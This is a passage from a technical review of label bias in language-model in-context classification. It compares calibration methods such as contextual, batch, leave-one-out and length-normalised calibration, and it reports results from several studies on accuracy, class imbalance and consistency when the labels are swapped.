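Sampling noise may explain part of this pattern, because each bias score comes from only 32 texts. If a task has two labels and 16 texts of each class, a very confident model that classifies 80% of each class correctly will score about 0.06 on average even if it has no bias. A model whose probabilities all stay near the middle will score lower. Instruction-tuned models tend to be more confident, so chance alone would raise their scores somewhat, though probably not as far as 0.14.

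A lower bias score also doesn't guarantee that accuracy is more even across labels. For each task, Reif and Schwartz chose the set of demonstrations with the lowest bias score out of five. This cut the base Llama-2 7B's average bias score from 0.077 to 0.024, but raised its RSD from 0.69 to 0.76. The base Mistral model showed the same pattern. Both measures fell for the other four models in the table.

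### Bias after calibration

Contextual calibration did little to improve these models' performance. It substantially worsened label bias in the instruction-tuned models and could also increase it in base models. Domain-context calibration reduced label bias in many settings, but mostly failed to in instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations.

These results contain some support for the fourth premise. With both methods, changes in performance went together with changes in both bias measures, so a correction that raised F1 had usually reduced bias as well. Performance was a reasonable guide to the direction of the change, but not to how much bias was left. (Part of the link with RSD is built into the measure.)

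Higher performance came with a noticeably higher bias score when Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned two models on 16 examples per task using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Performance rose well above what either calibration method achieved. The RSD, however, improved in every setting, so whether fine-tuning had reduced the bias depended on the measure.

They suspect that dummy inputs fail in instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning uses carefully written texts, which rarely include strings such as "N/A" or jumbled words. The models may therefore respond to dummy inputs in unusual ways that have little to do with how they treat real inputs.

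### Leave-one-out calibration

Their alternative, leave-one-out calibration, uses the demonstrations to measure the bias. The model could copy the answer if it labeled a demonstration that was still in the prompt, so each demonstration is removed from the prompt before the model labels it.

1. Remove one demonstration, with its label, from the prompt.
2. Have the model label the removed text, using the other demonstrations as the prompt.
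3. Repeat this for every demonstration, and average the label probabilities within each true class.
4. Average the results over the classes to get the reference distribution, and use it as in contextual calibration.

Suppose a prompt has three positive reviews and one negative review. The model assigns "Positive" a probability of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the positive reviews and 0.45 for the negative one. The plain average is 0.75, which is high partly because most of the reviews are positive. Averaging within each class first gives 0.85 and 0.45, which average 0.65. The model then answers "Positive" only when that probability is above 0.65.

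Removing a demonstration also changes the balance of the prompt. If there are four reviews of each class, removing a positive one leaves three positive and four negative, so majority label bias pushes the model towards "Negative" when the right answer is "Positive". The opposite happens when a negative review is removed. Averaging over the classes cancels the two effects if they are equally strong.

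With 8 or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration clearly beat both dummy-input methods on performance and on both bias measures, and it greatly improved the instruction-tuned models. It performed nearly as well as LoRA while leaving less bias and using much less compute. With four demonstrations, it often matched the best of the other calibration methods.

However, Reif and Schwartz describe the remaining RSD as considerable. On tasks with two labels, which make up 197 of the 279, this means the threshold was still some distance from the point where accuracy is equal in both classes. Apart from ties, such a point always exists, because raising the threshold lowers accuracy in one class and raises it in the other. An estimate based on eight texts will often miss it. But that point doesn't always give the highest overall accuracy, so a method can find the most accurate threshold and still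 leave some RSD.

All ten models date from 2023 and have 7 to 40 billion parameters. Reif and Schwartz say it is unclear whether their findings apply to larger models. Each task also had only one set of instructions. The Llama-2 chat models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, which might make them look less biased than they would be on new ones.

### Equal gains in accuracy, unequal bias

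*RBCorr* directly tests the fourth premise on a newer model, because it reports both accuracy and bias. All its test sets have equally common classes, and it measures bias as the distance between the model's answers and an even split. The formula is the same as for the bias score, but it uses the share of answers instead of the average probability. The table shows results for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B with two demonstrations. "Contextual" and "batch" refer to the two calibration methods.

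| Questions (number of labels) | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, contextual | Accuracy, batch | Bias, none | Bias, contextual | Bias, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (2) | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 0.203 | 0.021 | 0.117 |
| Reading comprehension, bAbI (2) | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 0.410 | 0.287 | 0.103 |
| Entailment, SNLI (3) | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Entailment, MNLI (3) | 49.2% | 57.9% | 58.0% | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.191 |
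| Humanities, MMLU (4) | 52.5% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 0.125 | 0.534 | 0.143 |

In these tests, the accuracy figures did not indicate which method left the model less biased. On MNLI, the two methods raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, but batch calibration removed over 40% of the measured bias and contextual calibration removed none. On the arithmetic questions, accuracy was again almost identical, but contextual calibration left much less bias than batch calibration. On SNLI, the method that gained more accuracy removed less bias.

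The MNLI result looks odd, since contextual calibration must have changed many answers to raise accuracy by 8.7 points. The bias may have moved to another label. With three labels, a model that answers "neutral" 67% of the time, "entailment" 33% of the time and never "contradiction" has a bias of about 0.33. If a correction changes these shares to 33% "neutral", no "entailment" and 67% "contradiction", the bias is still about 0.33. Accuracy could rise if the model is better at recognising contradictions. The published figures don't show which labels the model favoured after calibration, so this is a guess.

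In the instruction-tuned version, contextual calibration reduced bias on all six sets of yes-or-no and entailment questions, by 0.016 to 0.095, but increased it on all four sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, by 0.068 to 0.111. These results only partly agree with the finding that contextual calibration makes instruction-tuned models more biased. The type of question seems to matter at least as much as the type of model.

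*RBCorr* also proposes its own correction, which works like batch calibration except that it averages the log scores over 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers from each class. This correction removed the most bias in nearly all the comparisons. But when its offsets were reused with another model or prompt format, only about 10% kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. When they were reused on another dataset, 22% did. Low bias in one setting is therefore poor evidence of low bias in another.

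### Weak classes behind a good average

When a task has more labels, poor accuracy on one class has less effect on overall accuracy. Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, tested Llama-2-13B on 5,000 news articles from AGNews. The model was 75% accurate overall, but it correctly classified 97% of the business articles and only 19% of the technology articles. It labeled 822 of the 1,240 technology articles "business".

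Their measure, COBias, is the average difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes. It is 40 points in the two-class example, both before and after the reversal, and about 42 points for the news articles. Lin and You then used labelled examples to choose a fixed weight for each label's probability. Contextual calibration makes the same kind of correction without labelled examples. Accuracy on technology rose to 84%, accuracy on business fell to 85%, overall accuracy reached 88%, and COBias fell to about 7 points. Much of the weakness on technology therefore came from badly placed thresholds, which fixed weights could correct.

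In a further experiment across seven datasets, Llama-2-13B initially had an average accuracy of 59% and a COBias of about 40 points. When Lin and You chose the weights using only accuracy-related criteria, accuracy rose by 16 points and COBias fell by 13. When they also penalised COBias, accuracy rose by only 8 points, but COBias fell by 30. So even a correction fitted to labelled data can greatly improve accuracy and leave most of the imbalance in place. Accuracy and balance are especially likely to conflict when some classes are much more common than others, because errors on a rare class reduce overall accuracy only slightly.

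The effect is even stronger on DBPedia, which has 14 topics. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (Lin, Wang and You, 2025) reports that Llama-2-13B reached 88% accuracy overall but only 28% on the class "Nature". If the classes are equally common, a model could misclassify every article in one class and lose only about seven points of accuracy.

They argue that the weakest classes need corrections that vary with the input. Their method can give a class either a fixed weight or a triangular function, which scores a chosen middle range of probabilities highest. If the function peaks at 0.3, for example, an article with a 30% probability of "Nature" gets a higher score for that label than one with a 90% probability. This is useful if the model is seldom confident about real nature articles. The fitting procedure assigned fixed weights to most classes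 but used the functions more often for the weakest ones.

On DBPedia, the combined method raised accuracy from 88.2% to 94.7% and cut COBias from 16.2 to 6.0 points. Fixed weights alone achieved 93.4% accuracy and a COBias of 7.7 points. Averaged over seven datasets, the combined method was more accurate than fixed weights (72.2% against 69.2%) but slightly less balanced, with a COBias of 15.0 points against 14.3.

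Pooling results from several tasks can hide a bias, even when the measure is how often the model gives each answer. *TriCalRAG* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on four collections of computer logs in which half the incidents were anomalies. Without demonstrations or calibration, the model called 51.8% of all incidents anomalous, close to the true share, but the figure was 92% and 86% on two collections and 11% and 18% on the other two.

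F1 can also hide the bias when computed only for the class of interest, because a model that always predicts that class scores 0.67 on balanced data. When given no demonstrations, Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, scored between 0.67 and 0.72 on three of the log collections while labeling at least 98.7% of the incidents anomalous.

### Balanced answers from a model that can't do the task

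Guo and Yuan tested whether calibration can correct a model that gives nearly every input the same label. Their five models are mostly newer than the ones Reif and Schwartz used, and include Qwen3.5 from 2026. They applied several corrections to 86 combinations of model and label pair, each with eight demonstrations and equal numbers of inputs from the two classes. In 45 of these combinations, at least 80% of the answers went to one label. The other 41 were more balanced.

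Contextual calibration rebalanced 16 of the 45 lopsided cases. It rebalanced all seven of the milder ones, but only 9 of the 38 where one label had received at least 95% of the answers. It did better on the two models that write from left to right (10 of 19 cases) than on the three diffusion models (6 of 26). The standard was lenient, since a case counted as rebalanced if neither label received 80% or more of the answers. LLaDA-Instruct, for example, counted as rebalanced when it went from answering "circle" every time to answering it 68% of the time.

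Batch calibration rebalanced all 45 cases. Guo and Yuan take this as a sign of a bias that doesn't depend on the input, because a single offset per case was enough to restore balance. But the method makes balance likely whatever caused the imbalance. It subtracts the average log-odds, so some scores end up above zero and some below, and unless the scores are very unevenly spread, neither side will have more than 80% of them.

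The better evidence is that accuracy also recovered in 36 of the 45 cases, and reached at least 89% in 25 of them. In these cases, the model could already tell the two classes apart, but the bias had hidden this.

In the other nine, the answers became balanced but accuracy did not recover. Suppose a model's log-odds for "circle" vary between 7 and 9, and the variation has nothing to do with the input's true class. The model always answers "circle" and is right half the time. Subtracting the average, 8, leaves scores between −1 and 1, so the model now gives each answer about half the time. Its RSD has fallen from 1 to about zero, but it is still right only half the time. Accuracy and bias therefore have to be measured separately.

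Guo and Yuan saw the same thing on a larger scale with three new label pairs: "new" and "old", "valid" and "invalid", and "moral" and "immoral". With these labels and between 4 and 30 demonstrations, the answers were lopsided in 298 of 405 conditions. Batch calibration rebalanced the answers in all 298, but in 91 of them, nearly a third, accuracy stayed below 70%, too low for the answers to be much use.

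A follow-up experiment used news articles sorted into four classes. A condition counted as lopsided if one label received at least 70% of the answers. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 such conditions (92%), while contextual calibration repaired only 49 (5%). Having more labels probably makes calibration with a dummy input harder, because it has to measure the model's preference for each label against three others.

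In *TriCalRAG*'s logs, batch calibration doesn't always restore balance, even with two labels. The paper tested Mistral-Small and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A set-up counted as lopsided if the model called more than 85% or fewer than 15% of incidents anomalous. Across all the set-ups, batch calibration increased the number of lopsided cases by one, and contextual calibration reduced it by one. Among the eight set-ups without demonstrations, batch calibration raised the number from five to six, while contextual calibration reduced it to three.

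A skewed set of scores could produce this result. If 90 incidents have a log-odds of 3 and the other ten have −7, the average is 2. Subtracting it leaves 90 scores at 1 and ten at −9, so 90% of the answers are still the same label. *TriCalRAG* doesn't report the scores, so this is only one possible explanation.

Adding similar past incidents and their correct labels to the prompt worked better than either calibration method, and left no set-up lopsided. These examples change with each incident, so they can affect how the model ranks the incidents, whereas both calibration methods apply the same shift to every incident in a set-up.

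### Overshoot and repairs that fade

A correction can also harm a model that was working. In Guo and Yuan's tests, contextual calibration made 2 of the 41 healthy cases lopsided, a small number compared with the 16 lopsided cases it repaired. A variant of mutual-information scoring, which subtracts the log-odds the model gives the same input without demonstrations, made five healthy cases lopsided and repaired only four.

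Guo and Yuan built the contextual correction into the way the diffusion models write their answers, and it sometimes overshot. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and four demonstrations, LLaDA answered "safe" 59.5% of the time before the correction and 22.5% after it. A mild preference for "safe" had become a strong preference for "unsafe", a more extreme reversal than in the imaginary example. In another case, the share of answers that matched neither label rose from 1% to 23%. The same procedure could also work very well. With the labels "positive" and "negative", it moved LLaDA's share of "positive" answers from 88.5% to 51%.

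A correction that works on a short prompt can fail on a longer one. When Guo and Yuan corrected LLaDA's scores for "positive" and "negative" directly, the share of "positive" answers stayed between 56% and 61% with up to 16 demonstrations but returned to 100% with 24. With "new" and "old", the corrected share of "new" answers was 40% with eight demonstrations and 6.5% with 16. Guo and Yuan explain that the bias caused by the demonstrations outgrew the correction. Since contextual calibration measures the bias again for each prompt, the bias measured on the dummy inputs must not have grown as much as the bias on real ones.

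One number helped to predict when contextual calibration would succeed. Guo and Yuan call it the prior share:

prior share = | log-odds on the dummy inputs | / | average log-odds on the real inputs |

The prior share is the fraction of the model's average preference that the dummy inputs pick up. Suppose the average log-odds on real inputs is 6 and individual inputs are within 2 of that average. With a prior share of 0.9, the correction subtracts 5.4 and leaves scores between −1.4 and 2.6, so the model uses both labels. With a prior share of 0.5, it subtracts 3 and leaves scores between 1 and 5, so the model still gives every input the same label.

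Among the 38 most lopsided cases, contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 with a prior share below 0.55, five of the 15 between 0.55 and 0.8, and four of the five at 0.8 or above. Results for the same label pair could differ between models. For "circle" and "square", the prior share was 0.95 in Llama-3, and calibration cut the share of "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. In iLLaDA, the prior share for the same pair was 0.61, and calibration changed nothing.

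The prior share tests the first premise directly, because a low value means that an empty input shows only part of the bias that affects real inputs. Calculating it requires a batch of real inputs but no labels. Someone who has such a batch and knows that the classes are about equally common could use batch calibration instead.

These failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because most of the label pairs were artificial. A favourable film review, for instance, might be labelled "ancient" and an unfavourable one "modern". With "positive" and "negative", the natural labels for film reviews, contextual calibration brought all four lopsided models close to balance, although LLaDA's improvement later faded. With "safe" and "unsafe", natural labels for the safety questions, Llama-3 moved steadily towards balance, Qwen3.5 did so only with many demonstrations, and iLLaDA continued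 to answer "unsafe".

### A test that swaps the labels

Another way to look for remaining bias is to change what the labels mean and check whether the answers change accordingly. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate texts on numbered scales, for example from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive". They then reversed the scale in both the instructions and the demonstrations, and counted how many texts received a rating with a different meaning. A model biased toward the number 4 will rate the same text "positive" on the first scale and "negative" on the second, so removing that bias should reduce the number of changes.

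With contextual calibration, the share of ratings that changed on Qwen3-8B rose by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2.9 points, averaged over five datasets. These differences are small and come from three sets of demonstrations per dataset, so they are better evidence that calibration failed to help than that it did harm.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test without calibration on ten larger models, using film reviews and a five-point scale. The share of ratings that changed when the scale was reversed ranged from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. Not all of these changes come from a preference for certain numbers, since any alteration to the prompt may change the rating of a borderline review. When the researchers allowed some randomness in the answers, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings for six of the ten models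 than repeating the same prompt did.

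## Long labels, answer positions and written-out answers

Contextual calibration needs a short list of answers, such as "Positive" and "Negative", whose probabilities the user can read at one point in the text. Answers that are whole phrases, numbered options or paragraphs of reasoning ending in a verdict may not meet this condition.

### Labels of several tokens

Banking77, a dataset of messages to a bank, has 77 labels, such as "top up failed" and "balance not updated after cheque or cash deposit", which average about three and a half tokens. The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities whatever the input is. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* calls this label length bias. On a ten-topic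 dataset from Yahoo, without demonstrations, Llama 3.1-8B heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports".

The usual remedy is to take the *n*th root of the product for a label of *n* tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. But this can favor long labels whose later tokens are easy to guess from the first. If "Business" has a probability of 0.05 and the two tokens that complete "Business & Finance" have 0.9 each, the product is 0.04 but its cube root is 0.34, so the label now beats a one-token label with a probability of 0.2. With this remedy, Llama over-predicted "Business & Finance" instead.

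Dividing by the dummy input's probabilities doesn't solve the problem if one scores each label by the product of all its token probabilities. In the made-up example below, an article about health makes "Health" three times as probable as the dummy input does, and each token of the longer label twice as probable.

| | "Health" (1 token) | "Business & Finance" (3 tokens) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
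| Probability after the dummy | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 | |
| Probability after the article | 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256 | "Health" |
| Length normalisation only | 0.30 | 0.635 | "Business & Finance" |
| Contextual calibration only | 3 | 8 | "Business & Finance" |
| Both | 3 | 2 | "Health" |

A factor of two per token becomes a factor of eight over three tokens. Real inputs may well raise the probability of every label a little, since a model has less idea what should follow "N/A", and longer labels gain most from this. Normalised contextual calibration, the method that the paper proposes, takes the root before dividing. With a single dummy, its score is

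score(y) = ( P(y | input) / P(y | dummy) )^(1/n)

The researchers averaged over five dummy inputs and tested the method on eight datasets, with five demonstrations per prompt. The table gives macro-F1 (0 to 100) for Llama 3.1-8B.

| Dataset (number of labels) | No correction | Length normalisation | Contextual calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4) | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 (5) | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
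| DBPedia (14) | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| Banking77 (77) | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| Average of all eight | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

A model would score 1.0 on DBPedia if it gave every article the same one of the 14 equally common labels. The method that scored this low was an extended version of contextual calibration. The original used only the first token of each label, and later researchers usually avoided multi-token labels by renaming them, for example from "very positive" to "great". Neither approach would work for Banking77, where many labels differ only in their later words.

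Normalising for length also mattered more than the choice of reference distribution. Contextual, domain-context, batch and generative calibration had average scores between 15.4 and 22.2 on the eight datasets without normalisation, and between 62.1 and 65.9 with it.

Across the study's five models, the method did worse than no correction in nine of ten comparisons on AGNews and SST-5. The researchers point out that five demonstrations are enough to show the model every label when there are only four or five, so little bias may be left to correct. This mostly fits their results without demonstrations, where the method helped in eight of the ten comparisons. A user with only a few labels can therefore do without the method, but one with 77 labels probably needs it.

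Normalisation can change the ranking of inputs as well as move the threshold, because it divides the change in each label's log-probability by that label's length, giving labels of different lengths different slopes. If all the labels have the same length, the root makes practically no difference and the method reduces to contextual calibration.

The one-sided answers that Guo and Yuan found persisted when the label names had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain most of them. But some tokenizers split even a short word like "toxic" into two tokens, "to" and "xic", and a program that reads only the first token then counts correct answers as invalid.

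### Words, symbols and places in a list

When a prompt lists its options, each one has a meaning, a symbol such as "A" or "1", and a place in the list. A model might favour an option because of any of these. The preference for "circle" over "square" was for the word itself, because the prompts contained no list.

Swapping the words between options separates a preference for a word from a preference for a symbol or position. If a model answers "A" when the options are "A: cat, B: dog" and again when they are "A: dog, B: cat", it is following the symbol "A" or the first position, not the word. Telling those two apart requires another swap, with option B printed above option A.

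PriDe, a method that Zheng and colleagues designed for multiple-choice questions, estimates the preference for places by reordering the options of a few real questions. In a made-up case with two options, the model gives the first place a probability of 0.8 when the right answer is there and 0.6 when it isn't. The average, 0.7, is the estimated preference for the first place, which leaves 0.3 for the second. Dividing by these numbers gives:

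Right answer first: 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 against 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67, so the first option wins

Right answer second: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 against 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, so the second option wins

The method divides the model's probabilities by a reference distribution, as contextual calibration does, but estimates that distribution from real questions. Their content roughly cancels out because each answer appears in each position once. This avoids the doubtful assumption that "N/A" is neutral, but it requires extra runs on the questions used for the estimate.

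Wang and colleagues tried PriDe on Qwen3-8B in their study of numbered rating scales. Without correction, about 13% of ratings changed meaning when the researchers reversed the scale. PriDe raised this share by 0.7 percentage points and accuracy by 0.9 points, but both changes were smaller than the variation in the results. Neither PriDe nor contextual calibration, run with "N/A" as its only dummy input, made the ratings more consistent.

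This was a limited test of PriDe. The researchers estimated the preferences from ten texts and used only two orders, the scale and its reverse. On a five-point scale, "neutral" is third in both orders, so the estimate can't distinguish a preference for the third place from a preference for "neutral". Rotating the labels through all five places would have separated the two. The test also couldn't separate a preference for a number from a preference for its place, since "1" always came first.

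A scale on which 1 means "very positive" is unusual, and a model may read it less accurately. That may be a bigger problem than a preference for certain positions, and no fixed correction for positions or numbers would solve it.

Wang and colleagues got more consistent ratings with a different question. They showed the model one reference text for each class and asked which was closest in sentiment to the new text, then took the most common answer across five sets of references. On the three datasets with more than two classes, the share of ratings that changed fell by 18.1 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Some of the improvement may come from voting, which smooths out erratic answers whatever the question. But ratings became much less consistent when the model compared the new text directly with each demonstration, even though that method combined up to 50 answers per text.

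### Using calibration to diagnose a fault detector

*TriCalRAG* used calibration to test whether ordinary label bias was why its models labelled too many or too few computer incidents as anomalies. The researchers reasoned that if it was, correcting for it should restore the balance.

Calibration mostly failed to remove the imbalance. With two fixed worked examples in the prompt, six of eight set-ups were lopsided before correction, five after contextual calibration and six after batch calibration. The researchers concluded that a fixed correction for label preferences can't reproduce the benefit of showing the model similar past incidents.

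That conclusion is sound, but the test doesn't rule out label bias as a cause, because a correction can also fail by measuring the bias badly, as dummy inputs often do. The paper's results for Llama-3.1-70B are more informative. Without examples in the prompt, the model labeled 91% and 82% of incidents anomalous on two collections of logs, but 39% and 16% on the other two, although the true share was 50% in all four. The task instruction was the same for every collection, so a preference for a label name alone would have pushed the answers in the same direction each time. The logs must have contributed, either through their vocabulary, as in domain-label bias, or because the model misjudged what they showed.

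Replacing the incident with "N/A" would give the same correction for all four collections, so it couldn't lower the first two figures and raise the last two. The researchers didn't calibrate this model, but their result shows why a single dummy input would be unsuitable.

The calibration test also recorded answers differently from the main benchmark. In the benchmark, the models wrote a structured record with a verdict, a severity level, a cause and a remedy, and a program extracted the verdict. In the calibration test, the researchers read the probability of the verdict directly. They warn against treating the two sets of results as interchangeable.

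### Answers that follow other text

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "Positive" depends on both the prompt and that reasoning. The reasoning differs from one review to the next, so a prompt no longer has a single context in which to measure its bias.

One could let the model reason about "N/A" and then measure the label probabilities. But the model would probably write that there is no review to judge, and its label preference after that sentence may have little to do with its preference after a real analysis. One could instead keep the reasoning about a real review and replace only the review with "N/A". The dummy prompt would then contain a sentence such as "The critic praises the acting", which is evidence for "Positive", and dividing by the resulting probabilities would remove that evidence along with any bias.

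A correction applied to the final answer may also come too late. Suppose the model finishes its reasoning and gives "Positive" a probability of 99%, a log-odds of 4.60. Subtracting 0.48, the bias that GPT-3 showed on "N/A" in 2021, leaves 4.12, or 98%. Any bias towards "Positive" would have had its effect earlier, by influencing which parts of the review the model mentioned in its reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering was 3 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but the share of its ratings that changed when the scale was reversed was 9 points higher. Users may not know that a model has reasoned. The ten commercial and open models in the same study each returned a single visible character, but five of them generated an average of 126 to 512 hidden tokens per answer. Three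 of those five did so even though the researchers had asked them for minimal reasoning.

Free text has no list of labels to correct, and the 2021 paper corrected only the first token of such answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) instead adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The method makes many small random changes to these numbers and keeps moving in directions that make the answers in the demonstrations more probable. It needs no label names, so it also works for answers such as a list with the duplicates removed.

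They tested it on 12 tasks that a model can't solve from memory because they use meaningless strings of characters. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2-2B. Contextual calibration could be used on only two of the tasks. On one, deciding whether a list contains duplicates, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 69% to 60% and Qwen's from 73% to 60%.

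The new method doesn't measure or target label bias, so it doesn't replace contextual calibration. On the duplicates task, it made Qwen much more confident about "True" and "False" but only slightly more accurate. It also requires direct access to the embeddings and takes roughly 10 to 60 seconds per input.

### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

Guo and Yuan applied the contextual correction while diffusion models generated their answers. It rebalanced a few cases but had no effect on the strongest preferences, such as those for "circle" over "square" and between "true" and "false".

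These models write an answer over several passes, and the probabilities from a single pass usually, but not always, predict the finished answer. In 88% of 1,502 conditions across the five models, the share of positive labels differed by less than 10 percentage points between the single-pass predictions and the written answers. But with the labels "true" and "false" alternating in the prompt, the instruction-tuned LLaDA wrote "true" for 69–99% of inputs, although "true" was the more probable label on a single pass for only 15–48%. The single-pass probabilities would have classified 65–94% of the inputs correctly, so the model lost usable information while writing its answer.

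Batch calibration based on the single-pass probabilities would make the bias worse in this case. Those probabilities leaned slightly towards "false" on average, so the correction would shift predictions towards "true", which the model already wrote far too often. Anyone who calibrates such a model should therefore check the answers it writes.

### When the probabilities are unavailable

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read the probability of every token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* reported in November 2025 that many commercial services do not provide all of these probabilities, and that OpenAI's interface typically returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

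The top 20 tokens usually include "Positive" and "Negative" after a few demonstrations. They are not enough for 77 phrases, because the user needs the probability of every token in every phrase, including tokens the model was unlikely to write. Missing values are particularly dangerous in the reference distribution. If a label isn't in the top 20 for the dummy input, the user has to assume a small probability for it, and dividing by a number that is too small can make that label the prediction for every input.

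One can estimate the probabilities by running the same prompt many times with random sampling and counting the answers. With 100 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. This may be good enough for a dummy input, which needs measuring only once per prompt, but repeating the runs for every real input takes a lot of computation. Sampling can also miss rare labels. A label with a probability of 1% will be missing from 37% of sets of 100 runs.

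Other checks need only the written answers. One is to count how often a model gives each label, as *TriCalRAG* did with Claude Haiku 4.5. This works if the user knows roughly how common each class is. The program that extracts the answers needs checking too. An early version of the program in *TriCalRAG* rejected valid answers from Mistral-Small because the model had written text before them.

Counting answers can reveal a bias but can't correct it. A bare "Positive" doesn't show whether the model was nearly undecided or almost certain, so the user can't rank the inputs by confidence or adjust a threshold. To correct the bias, the user has to change the prompt and ask again, for example by adding similar labelled cases or the comparison to reference texts.

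Averaging the answers from a scale and its reverse takes less computation, and lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only about one point. It suits long scales better than yes-or-no questions. When two ratings on a five-point scale differ by two points, the average is the rating between them. With only two labels, conflicting answers average to a point halfway between the labels, and a fixed rounding rule gives every such case the same label. This creates a new label bias, which the user could avoid by sending the conflicting cases to a person.
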